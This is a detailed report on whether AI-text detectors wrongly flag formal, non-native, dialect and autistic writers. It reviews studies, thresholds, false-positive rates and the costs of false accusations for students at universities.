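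In another experiment, Smirnov compared human and AI texts that were equally typical by ELECTRA's internal measure, and detection of unfamiliar generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Detection hardly changed when Smirnov instead matched the texts on perplexity under an outside model. This may explain the weak correlations in the Czech study, which measured entropy with Llama and so could have missed a kind of typicality internal to each detector. The result also calls for some caution, because a measure taken from inside a detector is more likely than an independent one to track that detector's scores, though Smirnov reports several checks against circularity.

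Typical prose is a problem because AI text is so typical. Between 74% and 98% of output from commercial models of 2025 had lower perplexity than the median text by a professional human writer. A detector that relies on typicality will tend to put the most polished people on the machine's side of the line. How many it flags depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold for the ELECTRA detector | Formal human writing flagged |
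|---|---|
| Default setting | 70% |
| 1% false positives on the reference human texts | 40% |
| Catches 90% of AI text like that in its training data | 5.5% |
| Catches 90% of AI text from unfamiliar generators | 69% |

The last row matters most for a detector that must handle text from new models. The figures come from Smirnov's detector, whose training set was built around mostly informal human answers, and a different training set would give different figures. But the pattern also appeared among 56 publicly deployed detectors. Those that did better on unfamiliar generators tended to flag formal human writing more often, and none did well on both. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) likewise found that formal, even-paced human writing often produced false positives, though detectors trained on more diverse text made fewer. In the Czech study, the word-count detector did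 worst on thesis abstracts.

### A proposed impossibility result

Smirnov goes further and argues that, under certain conditions, no adjustment of the threshold can make such a detector fair. The proof relies on four assumptions:

1. Among human texts, the score depends only on typicality, and a more typical text never gets a lower score.
2. At any threshold in practical use, more formal texts than informal ones exceed it.
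3. Formal human writing and AI text overlap considerably in typicality.
4. Some other feature separates AI text from formal human writing, at least for a known generator.

Under the first assumption, choosing how much AI text to catch also fixes the cut-off in typicality, and with it the false positive rate of every group of writers. The second then guarantees that formal writers have the higher rate. Rescaling the scores changes nothing, because it leaves the order of the texts as it was. The third assumption sets a minimum. If the detector catches a share $t$ of AI text, and the total variation distance between AI text and formal writing in typicality is $\delta$, then

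$$\text{false positive rate for formal writers} \geq t - \delta$$

To take invented figures, if the distance is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of AI text must flag at least 60% of formal writers. The fourth assumption allows a detector to avoid this by using the other feature, but Smirnov's experiments suggest that such features identify particular generators and stop working when a new one appears.

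The proof therefore covers detectors that rely on typicality alone. The broader claim, that a detector made fair to formal writers always loses the ability to catch new generators, rests on experiments in which six families of remedies failed, and Smirnov acknowledges that it is not a theorem. The first assumption also failed for a much larger detector, with 8 billion parameters. Changing that detector's threshold cut false positives on *New York Times* journalism from 61% to 16% while it still caught 90% of AI text.

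### Which writers are exposed

Smirnov concludes from these results that the lasting harm falls on fluent, formal prose by native writers, and that the bias is not against non-native English. With the threshold set to catch 90% of AI text, the detector wrongly flagged 8.0% of formal student essays, which Smirnov treats as native writing, and 7.1% of scientific texts. The rate was about 0.1% for learners' essays from the First Certificate, a Cambridge English exam, and equally low for African American English and for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

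Results in other settings were less reassuring. At the default threshold, the rate for Hinglish was 46.5%. Smirnov trained detectors with fairness in mind and required them to catch 90% of text from unfamiliar generators. Those built on two of the models flagged at most 13% of the Cambridge essays, but the one built on ELECTRA flagged 46%. Training on examples of formal human writing helped formal writers, but remedies sometimes increased errors for other writers. One aggressive version reduced the false positive rate on formal essays to 14% but raised it to 80% on the Cambridge essays.

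"Non-native" is also too broad a label here. Exam candidates at that level make mistakes that keep their prose atypical. A Brazilian chemist who writes careful, correct English for journals has more in common with the formal writers.

### Better words and better grammar

One of Smirnov's experiments seems to contradict the Stanford study, in which false flags became much rarer after Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays. In Smirnov's experiment, minimal grammar corrections to non-native writers' essays raised the detector's estimate that they were AI text by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the effect on native writing that was already fluent. Corrections to clean newspaper text had almost no effect, which suggests that the editing tool doesn't itself make text look machine-written, although it presumably had little to change there.

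The two edits change predictability in opposite directions. Correcting "mach" to "much" lowers the perplexity of the four-word example from 5.7 to 2.8, and replacing "much" with "kindly" raises it again. The Stanford team's reverse experiment is consistent with this pattern. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, notes that simplifying the American essays' vocabulary lowered their perplexity and led detectors to flag more of them.

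Some detectors may therefore be more likely to flag a learner who uses a grammar checker and keeps the same plain vocabulary than one who leaves the mistakes in. Professional editing usually changes both grammar and wording, so its net effect is hard to predict. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares detectors' scores for the same document before and after such editing. Binoculars seems less sensitive to grammar, since its scores stayed the same when the EssayForum essays were corrected.

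### The conditions of writing

Prose can be predictable for reasons other than the writer's level of English. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of Russian texts, Kirichenko (2026) argues that rigid tasks, house styles and templates narrow a writer's choices. If a group often writes under such conditions, those conditions may explain part of its higher false positive rate. TOEFL candidates, for example, answer set questions with stock phrases.

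Kirichenko tested the effect of writing conditions on machine text, where the author can be held constant. Four AI models each wrote on 45 tasks under different instructions, and four methods scored the results. Compared with a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief made the texts look more machine-like to a style index and a trained classifier. The other two methods, average surprise and a language model acting as judge, showed no clear change. When a brief told the models to avoid typical features of machine writing, three methods rated the texts as less machine-like and the judge rated them as more so.

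These results show that instructions alone can change a score, but not how much of any gap between human groups has the same cause. Kirichenko could not run the same test on the human texts, because each level of editorial control coincided with a single genre. The classifier's median false positive rate was 6.6% for formal texts, 4.3 percentage points higher than for the other human texts in the same tests. Since all the formal texts were scientific papers, Kirichenko describes this as a difference between kinds of text and rejects the label of demographic unfairness.

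A student who mostly writes template-bound reports faces the same risk of a false flag under either description, but the distinction matters more for finding a remedy. If conditions are responsible, native writers given the same template should be flagged about as often, and testing a detector on that kind of assignment would reveal the problem. The GRE study that Schnell cites is consistent with this, since native and non-native candidates took the same standardised exam. But its detectors were also trained on GRE essays, so the effect of equal conditions cannot be separated from the effect of training on suitable human writing.

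## Do current detectors still flag non-native writers more often?

Some detectors still flag non-native writers more often, but in recent tests the gap is usually a few percentage points. Liang and colleagues found a far larger gap in 2023, when detectors flagged 61% of essays by non-native writers and 5% of those by native writers. A few detectors now flag non-native writers slightly less often than native writers, and the most accurate free ones show little or no gap. There is less evidence on the commercial products that universities buy, because independent testers have rarely published separate figures for non-native writers.

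The largest test to compare English learners with other writers used essays from American schools. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by pupils in grades 6 to 12, aged roughly 11 to 18. Pupils classed as English-language learners, the US school category for those still acquiring English, wrote 10,664 of the essays. The data also included each pupil's gender and race, and whether the pupil was economically disadvantaged. All 16 detectors are publicly available, and some are versions of one tool trained on different data. The test did not include Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram.

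The team chose each detector's threshold so that, on 1,000 sample texts, it wrongly flagged human essays about as often as it missed machine-written ones. A weak detector can meet this standard while wrongly flagging many human essays. The team's benchmark results imply that Desklib, a free classifier, wrongly flagged about 2% of human essays, Binoculars about 12% and Ghostbuster about 34%.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression for each detector to estimate how much a characteristic such as learner status changes the odds of a false flag when the other characteristics are held constant, along with the essay's length and perplexity. Because tiny effects can be statistically significant in a sample this large, they calculated how much each characteristic contributed to the regression's predictions and counted only contributions above 5% as meaningful.

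Ten detectors were significantly more likely to flag learners, two were significantly less likely, and four showed no significant effect. The effect was also meaningful in four of the ten, which appear first in this table, above the three most accurate detectors in the test:

| Detector | AUROC | Learners' average score minus other pupils' | Odds of a false flag for learners relative to others | Contribution of learner status |
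|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostbuster | 0.67 | 0.143 | 2.6 | 6.5% |
| ZipPy | 0.26 | 0.135 | 1.3 | 14.8% |
| BiScope (trained on essays) | 0.81 | 0.016 | 1.3 | 5.3% |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 0.48 | 0.180 | 1.3 | 79.1% |
| Desklib | 0.99 | 0.001 | 1.3 | 0.0% |
| Glimpse | 0.95 | 0.047 | 1.2 | 0.9% |
| Binoculars | 0.91 | 0.010 | 1.6 | 0.5% |

The average scores are probably averages of yes-or-no verdicts, in which case a difference of 0.143 means about 14 more false flags per 100 essays. Only three of the 16 detectors had a difference above 0.05, and two of those three did worse than guessing on these essays. DeTeCtive's MAGE version was slightly worse, and ZipPy usually rated human essays as more machine-like than machine-written ones.

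Across all 16 systems, more accurate detectors tended to make errors that depended less on the factors in the regression (correlation about −0.49). This evidence is only suggestive because the sample is small and some of the systems are closely related.

Learners had 1.6 times higher odds of a false flag from Binoculars than pupils whose essays had the same length and perplexity, but the raw difference between the groups was only 0.01. Liang and colleagues thought detectors disadvantaged learners through perplexity, and holding perplexity constant removes that effect from the comparison. The raw difference is the better guide for a pupil who might face an accusation.

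### Race and family income

Stowe and colleagues found racial differences among English learners when they divided the pupils into 16 groups by gender, race, English-learner status and economic status. Before that, race had seemed to matter little. Seven detectors flagged non-White English learners significantly more often than everyone else, but only one did so for White English learners. For three detectors, the effect was significant for non-White boys who were English learners but not for non-White girls who were.

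Part of this contrast may come from the size of the groups. There were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, so a gap among White learners had to be nearly three times as large to be significant. DeTeCtive's MAGE version was the only detector that flagged White learners more often, and it did so for economically disadvantaged boys, by 0.10, compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for the groups of non-White learners. Race may also stand in for first language, which the regression did not include. Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander pupils and less likely to flag those by Black pupils, so grouping these pupils together as non-White hides opposite results.

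Economic disadvantage often had the opposite effect to learner status. Eight detectors were significantly less likely to flag disadvantaged pupils, but five were more likely to, including Glimpse and Binoculars, two of the three most accurate. Of the five meaningful effects, three came from versions of BiScope, which flagged better-off pupils more often, and two came from Ghostbuster and a small classifier called E5, which flagged disadvantaged pupils more often. BiScope may have flagged better-off pupils more because they write more polished prose, which Smirnov found detectors tend to flag.

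Human readers did no better than the weak detectors. Three experts judged a sample of essays and machine-written continuations, and were right between 45% and 53% of the time. Their errors showed no significant bias. However, each expert may have read as few as 25 human-written texts from a given group, which is too few to detect a moderate bias.

### Learners and dialects in BAID

Stowe and colleagues tuned their thresholds, which an ordinary user of a free detector is unlikely to do. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four free detectors at their default settings. All three work for Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly. Their collection has more than 200,000 samples and covers seven possible sources of bias: demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to generate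 a counterpart to each human text.

The learners' essays come from ASAP 2.0, one of the three collections that Stowe and colleagues used. The shares of human essays that each detector recognised as human imply these false positive rates:

| Detector | Learners | Other pupils | Machine versions of learners' essays caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23% | 15% | 99% |
| E5 | 80% | 76% | 99% |
| RADAR | 37% | 35% | 61% |
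| ZipPy | 83% | 77% | 43% |

All four detectors flagged essays by English learners more often than essays by other pupils, by between two and eight percentage points. With at most 4,000 essays in each group, RADAR's two-point gap could be due to chance, but the other gaps are too large for that. The gaps are small compared with the detectors' error rates for all pupils. Even Desklib, the best of the four, wrongly flagged 15% of essays by pupils who were not English learners, and ZipPy flagged human essays far more often than machine-written ones.

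For dialects, Basu and colleagues used short messages in Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), African American English and standard American English. The figures for three of the detectors were:

| Detector | Singlish | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib: human messages flagged | 74% | 80% | 65% |
| Desklib: machine messages caught | 67% | 66% | 88% |
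| E5: human messages flagged | 65% | 29% | 3% |
| E5: machine messages caught | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| ZipPy: human messages flagged | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| ZipPy: machine messages caught | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ZipPy looks fair only because it labelled almost every message human, including those written by machines. E5 did the same with standard American English, but on Singlish it did worse than chance, flagging 65% of messages by people and 9% of the machine imitations. The paper's results for RADAR contradict each other, with one set implying that it flagged 75% of human Singlish messages and another that it flagged about 99%.

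The remaining detector, Desklib, flagged the two dialects 9 and 15 percentage points more often than standard American English. This is consistent with the complaint that detectors penalise dialect speakers. However, the messages came from separate collections, so they may also differ in topic, length or platform. Desklib also flagged almost two-thirds of the standard messages. A Singaporean student would rarely write an essay in the Singlish of a text message, so these rates are weak evidence of how detectors treat coursework in the established varieties of English.

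### The same manuscript before and after editing

*Style as a Confound* compares documents by non-native writers before and after a native-speaking editor revised them. This avoids the problem that comparisons between groups always leave some doubt about whether the texts were alike. The study draws on 135,389 documents sent to Wordvice, an editing company based in South Korea, between 2018 and 2025. About half were academic papers, more than a third were for admissions applications, and the median length was 950 words. Company policy allowed editors to use AI only to catch mechanical errors such as faulty punctuation.

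Some 104,752 of the documents date from 2018 to 2022. The researchers treated these as written before ChatGPT was in general use, so that any flag on them is an error. Across 13 detectors, false positive rates ran from almost 0% to 100%, and editing raised some and lowered others:

| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
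| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The paper also gives a second set of figures for the same period, which differs slightly from the first. For example, RADAR's rate on the originals is 88.3% in the second set. For each detector in the table whose rate changed, the change is in the same direction in both sets.

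Heavier editing generally produced larger shifts in detector scores. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 among the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 among the most heavily edited. Entropy-based scores moved the other way, towards "machine", as one would expect if editors replace a learner's odd phrasing with more predictable wording. But the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in score changes. The researchers considered the shifts large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13 detectors.

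The study does not measure bias against non-native writers directly, because it has no manuscripts by native writers for comparison. If an editor's changes bring a text closer to what a native academic would have written, the results suggest that MAGE disadvantages non-native authors and Fast-DetectGPT favours them. But an edited manuscript keeps its author's structure and argument, so it is an imperfect substitute for a native writer's work.

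One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, which has an interest in showing that detectors are unreliable because its customers risk accusations over text that a human editor has improved. Comparing versions is still a sound design, and not all the results favour the company, since some detectors were more likely to flag its customers' text after paid editing.

### How much the threshold explains

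The 100% rate for log-rank is mostly a product of the chosen threshold. The 13 detectors report scores on different scales, so the researchers converted each one to a number between 0 and 1 and flagged everything above 0.5. Under the conversion formula, a text counted as human only if its log-rank, an average of logarithms, was above 5.5. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, this corresponds to a typical position of

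$$e^{5.5} \approx 245$$

To pass, a writer's tokens had to rank, on average, about 245th among the model's guesses. The average score of 0.98 implies that tokens in these manuscripts typically ranked about fifth. Hardly any readable prose could have passed, whatever the writer's first language.

Fast-DetectGPT had a similar problem. Its cut-off was zero, close to the average score for human-written text in the tests by Bao and colleagues, and a threshold there will flag many writers of every background.

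The near-zero rate for Binoculars is also questionable. In the original tool, a low ratio indicates machine writing, but the paper's conversion formula gives higher AI scores to higher ratios. Unless the researchers inverted the ratio first, the 0.1% refers to manuscripts that the original tool would have classified as human-written.

Results on RAID, a general benchmark covering many kinds of text, show how far a threshold can move the false positive rate. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, reproduce them:

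| Detector | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 8.7% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| RADAR | 7.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT flagged about the same share of the general human writing in RAID as of the Wordvice manuscripts. Second-language English therefore isn't needed to explain their high rates on the manuscripts.

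The threshold cannot explain the high rates for the other two detectors. At the same setting, OpenAI's detector flagged 6.6% of human texts in RAID and 92.7% of the manuscripts, and RADAR flagged 3.5% and 75.8%. The manuscripts' formal academic style might explain the difference, since Smirnov found very high rates on formal human prose. Features of second-language writing might also explain it, and separating the two would require a comparison with manuscripts by academics who are native English speakers. The difference for OpenAI's detector is so large that it would also be worth checking whether the researchers swapped its "real" and "fake" scores.

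### Detectors with low false positive rates

The clearest early evidence against a general bias is the GRE study that Schnell cites. Yang Jiang's team at ETS, which runs the GRE and the TOEFL, measured native and non-native candidates separately and found no evidence that non-native candidates were disadvantaged.

This 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest, and its figures are ETS's own, for detectors ETS built. A university lecturer who sets a new essay question also has nothing like the GRE answers ETS used to train its detectors. Hao's *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), written for ETS, examines whether such detectors also work on essays by other language models.

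GPTZero and Pangram, by contrast, are meant for text of any kind. Jabarian and Imas, who did not help develop either detector, found low error rates for both in their 2025 comparison. They reported results by the type and length of text rather than by the writer's first language, so a bias against non-native writers could have gone unnoticed.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides a better test for this question. It analysed 7,462 real applications from 2020 to 2025 to a master's programme in public policy at an American university, each with at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. The applicants from 2020 to 2022 had almost no opportunity to use ChatGPT, which came out one day before the last of those deadlines. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of these applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Per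 essay, the false-positive rates were at most 0.3% and 0.1%, respectively.

Isley and colleagues checked non-native writers approximately, by looking at international applicants and at those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for them, but give no figures for either group. If about half of all the applicants applied before ChatGPT, GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 30 people. That is enough to rule out anything like the 2023 gap, but too few to tell easily whether non-native applicants were, say, one and a half times as likely as the rest to be wrongly flagged. These applicants were also proficient enough to apply for postgraduate study in English. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, though the university supplied the essays.

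The low rates depend on a strict definition of a flag. Isley and colleagues counted a GPTZero result only if the tool labelled an essay "AI written" with high confidence. Both products also have a "mixed" label for texts that appear partly human and partly machine-written. When the researchers included that label, Pangram flagged 6.3% to 11.9% of pre-ChatGPT applicants, depending on the year. GPTZero flagged 4.7% to 6.8% when they included both mixed and lower-confidence results. A university that treated "mixed" as proof of misconduct would accuse many more honest applicants than the low rates imply.

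In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. International applicants probably used AI more, since GPTZero had flagged hardly anyone before ChatGPT. Without data from those earlier years, a critic might have attributed the whole difference to detector bias.

The vendors' own tests of GPTZero, Pangram and Turnitin had largely reassuring results, and the admissions study makes such results more plausible for well-prepared adults. However, no independent test of any of the three products has yet reported a separate false positive rate for a large group of non-native university students.

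### Autistic writers and the ICNALE corpus

Autistic people, like non-native writers, report that detectors falsely flag their writing more often than other people's. Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested this complaint in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. They ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on 59,947 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with a similar style of post. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. After the researchers cut 33,216 longer posts to exactly 300 words each, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

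The gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant and corresponds to about 50% higher odds of a false flag after controlling for other text features. More predictable wording does not seem to be the cause, because the posts from autism forums had slightly higher perplexity. But the researchers could not verify who was autistic, and some posts from after 2020 may have been machine-written. The result is also weak evidence about current products because the detector is so old.

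Li and Wan tested detectors using ICNALE, a collection of essays by learners of English in Asia. They took 5,138 short essays on two set topics by 2,569 people, and had 12 language models write parallel essays while imitating each writer's background. Their summary reports that the writer's proficiency significantly affected the accuracy of every detector, and that the role of English in the writer's country did so for nearly all of them.

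Those results mostly measure how well detectors catch machine-written essays in the style of a given kind of person, because "accuracy" here combines human and machine texts, and machines wrote 12 of every 13 essays. They are therefore not evidence that detectors wrongly flag learners. Accuracy was usually lower for native speakers. Binoculars, for example, was right about 94.8% of the time for essays at the lowest proficiency level and 89.8% for native speakers. A lower figure could mean more false flags on native writers, more missed machine imitations of them, or both. Only 73 of the writers were native speakers, so even a separate false positive rate for them would have been imprecise.

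### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Detectors | Writers | Text and length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stowe and colleagues | 16 free systems, tuned thresholds | US pupils, with 10,664 essays by learners and 31,079 by others | School essays | Learners' average score higher for 12 systems, by up to 0.18, and lower for 4, by up to 0.02 |
| Basu and colleagues | 4 free systems, default thresholds | US pupils, at most 4,000 essays per group | School essays | 2 to 8 points higher for learners |
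| *Style as a Confound* | 13 free systems, one threshold for all | Non-native writers only | Manuscripts, median 950 words | No native writers to compare |
| Jiang | ETS's own | GRE candidates, native and non-native | Exam essays | No evidence of a disadvantage for non-native writers |
| Jabarian and Imas | 4, including GPTZero and Pangram | Not separated by first language | Passages, some under 50 words | Not measured |
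| Isley and colleagues | GPTZero and Pangram | Applicants to a US master's programme | Essays of about 250 to 500 words | No evidence of one, but no figures by group |
| Chambers and Kelley | OpenAI's 2019 detector | Reddit users, likely autistic and general | Posts cut to 300 words | 0.5 points higher for likely autistic writers |
| Li and Wan | 10 free systems | 2,496 learners and 73 native speakers | Short essays | False positives not reported by group |

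Different thresholds explain some of the disagreement, even between studies of similar essays. Stowe and colleagues and Basu and colleagues both tested Desklib on American school essays. At the default threshold, its flag rate was eight percentage points higher for English learners than for other pupils. With a threshold tuned to school essays, the difference was 0.001. The two teams used different selections of essays, but the change in threshold is the most likely reason. When a detector flags only about 2% of human essays, the rates for two groups are unlikely to differ by several points, although one group may still be proportionally more likely to be flagged.

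Tuning the threshold helps only if the detector can tell human from machine writing. ZipPy could not do this on school essays, and its gap was 6 points at the default setting and about 13 in the tuned test. Much of the remaining evidence of bias comes from similarly poor detectors. That evidence still matters because anyone can download these detectors and a teacher may not know how poor they are, but it does not show that GPTZero or Pangram fail in the same way.

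Non-native writers also differ in the errors they make and how formally they write. They include American pupils still learning English, Korean scientists drafting journal articles and postgraduate applicants with good TOEFL scores. The reassuring results for GPTZero and Pangram come from tests on the applicants' writing. Testing both products on the school essays that Stowe and colleagues collected would show whether the results extend to less proficient writers.

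## What does a false flag cost a student, and what have institutions changed?

The detector described earlier catches 80 of the 100 machine-written essays in a batch of 1,000. If its false positive rate is 1%, about one in ten of its flags is wrong. If the rate is 5%, it flags 45 of the 900 human-written essays, and 36% of its flags are wrong.

Both rates could occur in the same cohort. Say that native writers hand in 800 of the essays and non-native writers 200, that a tenth of each group's essays are machine-written, and that the false positive rate is 1% for native writers and 5% for non-native writers:

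| | Native writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays flagged | 64 | 16 |
| Honest essays flagged | 7 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 10% | 36% |

In this example, non-native writers submit a fifth of the essays but receive more than half of the false flags. The 5% figure is only an illustration, and recent tests of the better detectors found smaller gaps.

If non-native writers use AI more than others do, flags on their work are more likely to be correct. If 30% of their essays were machine-written instead of 10%, only about 13% of the flags on them would be wrong. But a non-native student who doesn't use AI would still have a 5% chance of a false flag on each essay.

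The risk also builds up over a degree. If $f$ is the false positive rate and a student hands in $n$ honest essays, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A student who writes 24 essays without AI has a 21% chance of at least one false flag if the detector's false positive rate is 1%, and a 71% chance if the rate is 5%. These figures assume that errors on different essays are independent, which is unrealistic because detectors respond to habits of style. In practice, fewer students would probably receive a false flag than the figures imply, but some would receive several. A panel that takes a second flag as confirmation of the first may be wrong, because the same habits may have caused both.

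Even a low false positive rate can produce many false flags across a whole university. Washington State University ran 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in one term. Its vice provost, Davis (2026), calculated in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that a 1% rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. Do cites a similar estimate from Vanderbilt University of 750 false flags from 75,000 papers. Neither university counted actual errors, and both estimates are slightly too high because a false positive rate applies only to human-written work.

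### Six complaints to the ombuds service

The OIA, which handled the case of the student who looked up synonyms, published summaries of six complaints about AI in July 2025. It upheld two in full and one in part, and rejected two. The sixth was settled.

In the synonyms case, the OIA checked the full transcript of the oral examination and found no admission of using AI to paraphrase. Under its own procedures, the university should have asked for notes and earlier drafts, but it had not. The OIA recommended that the university consider the allegation afresh.

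Another international student received a zero and had to resubmit after Turnitin reported substantial AI content. The student had used Grammarly and believed this was allowed because English was not their first language. The university shared none of its evidence before the oral examination, and the examiners asked about the subject without letting the student explain how they had produced the work. The OIA upheld the complaint in full. It criticised the university for not addressing the student's point about Grammarly, but did not rule on whether using Grammarly was acceptable.

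Only one summary ends with the university clearing the student, who was autistic. The software had flagged one of the student's earlier essays, and the university had accepted then that the student had not used AI. This time it gave the student a zero, although they had supplied plans and notes. The OIA found that the panel had not properly considered this material and had not shared all of its evidence. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

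In the settled case, a postgraduate submitted earlier drafts to contest a charge based on Turnitin's score and fake references. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why the drafts did not persuade it, and the university agreed to reconsider the case.

The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted undeclared AI use in a dissertation. It also rejected one from an MBA student who had run a marker's feedback through a detector and concluded that AI had written part of it. In the MBA case, the university argued that detectors were unreliable, and the OIA agreed that they can be.

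In *Catching the wrong students*, a blog post for the Higher Education Policy Institute, Aformeziem counts four case summaries from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), three of them about international or second-language students. The OIA published six and describes the student as international in two. In those two, it objected to how the universities had handled the evidence, but did not find that the detector had misjudged the student because of their English.

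The OIA's *Casework note*, the guidance that accompanied the summaries, addresses language more directly. Universities should consider whether the way a student writes, for instance as a second-language speaker, has unfairly led them to suspect AI use. They have to prove misconduct on the balance of probability, without requiring the student to disprove it, and should give the student the detection report in time to respond.

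Few of these disputes reach the OIA. In its annual report for 2025, the OIA said that its AI casework had not grown rapidly. Students normally have to go through their own university's process first, so the OIA's caseload is a poor guide to how many are falsely accused.

### The cost of being accused

An accusation can harm a student before the university has decided whether it is true. Bergin (2025) reported on Madeleine, a nursing student at Australian Catholic University who was accused of AI cheating during her final placement, while she was applying for graduate jobs. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" during the six-month investigation, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). The university recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. A deputy vice-chancellor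 called those figures substantially overstated and said the university had dismissed around a quarter of referrals after investigation. The university stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

The university dismissed a quarter of referrals, but the share of flags that were false could be higher or lower, because some of the students whose cases it dropped may have used AI and some of those it found guilty may not have. At Washington State, a third of hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had offered only a detector's result. Davis took this as a reason to cancel the software, though it is stronger evidence that the cases were weak than that the students were innocent.

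UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, describes a student who expected an interrogation but got a five-minute video call, in which they were asked only why their writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the allegation the following week. A survey of students at two Australian universities found extreme anxiety among those accused of misconduct, according to UWA's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, but the survey covered misconduct investigations in general.

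Students can also go to court. According to the law firm Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, one student sued Adelphi University in New York, with some success, after a misconduct finding that followed a Turnitin score of 100%.

Writers outside universities usually have no hearing. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that editors are using detectors to screen out machine-generated submissions. Writers who say they were falsely accused are left wondering what triggered the accusation. An editor can reject a piece without giving a reason, so a freelancer writing in a second language might never learn that a detector was involved.

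### Text that a student wrote and a machine edited

Students can get many kinds of help short of having a chatbot write the whole essay, such as looking up a synonym, correcting grammar with a program, translating their own draft, or asking a chatbot to rewrite a paragraph. Universities differ on which of these they allow, and a detector analyzes only the final wording.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested how detectors treat AI editing. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Google's Gemini 3 Flash edited each abstract without access to the article, and separately wrote a new abstract from the article alone. Pangram and GPTZero then scored every version, with the threshold at 0.50. They flagged these shares:

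| Abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, original | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–2015, edited by Gemini | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2013–2015, written by Gemini | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| 2023–2025, original | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–2025, edited by Gemini | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| 2023–2025, written by Gemini | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which predate ChatGPT. Flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because some authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent originals in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. Scores tended to be higher for text with more long words and academic vocabulary, but Karr and colleagues measured this across originals and rewrites combined.

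Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to make each abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something, which invites much more than grammar correction. They call these edits light and treat them as a stand-in for the help that university guidelines allow, which is generous. The flag rates of 64% to 80% for Pangram and 38% to 49% for GPTZero therefore don't measure the risk to a student who accepts a few punctuation corrections.

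The study covered no student essays and did not identify non-native writers. Its findings still matter for them because they have more reason to want this kind of help. Aformeziem cites research by Arslan and colleagues in which international students in the UK used AI mainly to overcome language barriers and cope with unfamiliar academic conventions. Suppose that 40% of non-native students and 10% of native students have a chatbot polish their own drafts, and a detector flags half of the polished texts. It would flag 20% of non-native students and 5% of native students for polishing alone, even if it never flagged an essay written without AI.

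Turnitin also has trouble measuring partial AI use. *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a test of 81 sample essays by Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic who also runs an AI company. Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays, but when AI had written 15% to 40% of the words, it often reported a higher share, which could make modest help look like a serious offence. Turnitin replied that the sample was small and artificial, and that essays with more AI writing did receive higher AI scores.

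### Is a flag on an edited essay an error?

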